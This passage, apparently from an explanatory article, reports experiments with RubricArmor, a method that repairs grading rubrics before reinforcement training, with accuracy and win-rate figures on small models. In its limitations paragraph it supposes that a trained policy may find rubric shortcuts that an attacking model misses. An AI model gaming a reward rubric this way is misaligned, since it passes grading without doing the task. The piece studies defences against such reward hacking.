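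The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% after repair and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the model only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

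In tests on three small models trained on 2,000 queries, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the benefit varied. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% after training on repaired rubrics and 18.2% after training on unrepaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%.

Repairing a rubric before training can't prevent saturation, and the attacking model may miss shortcuts that a policy finds over hundreds of steps. The experiments don't compare RubricArmor with revising the rubric during training, so they don't show whether it could replace the changing emphasis that seems to have helped MetaRubric. If the refund agent's developers repair their rubric first and still need to change it later, they should save the repaired version and keep grading every checkpoint on it.
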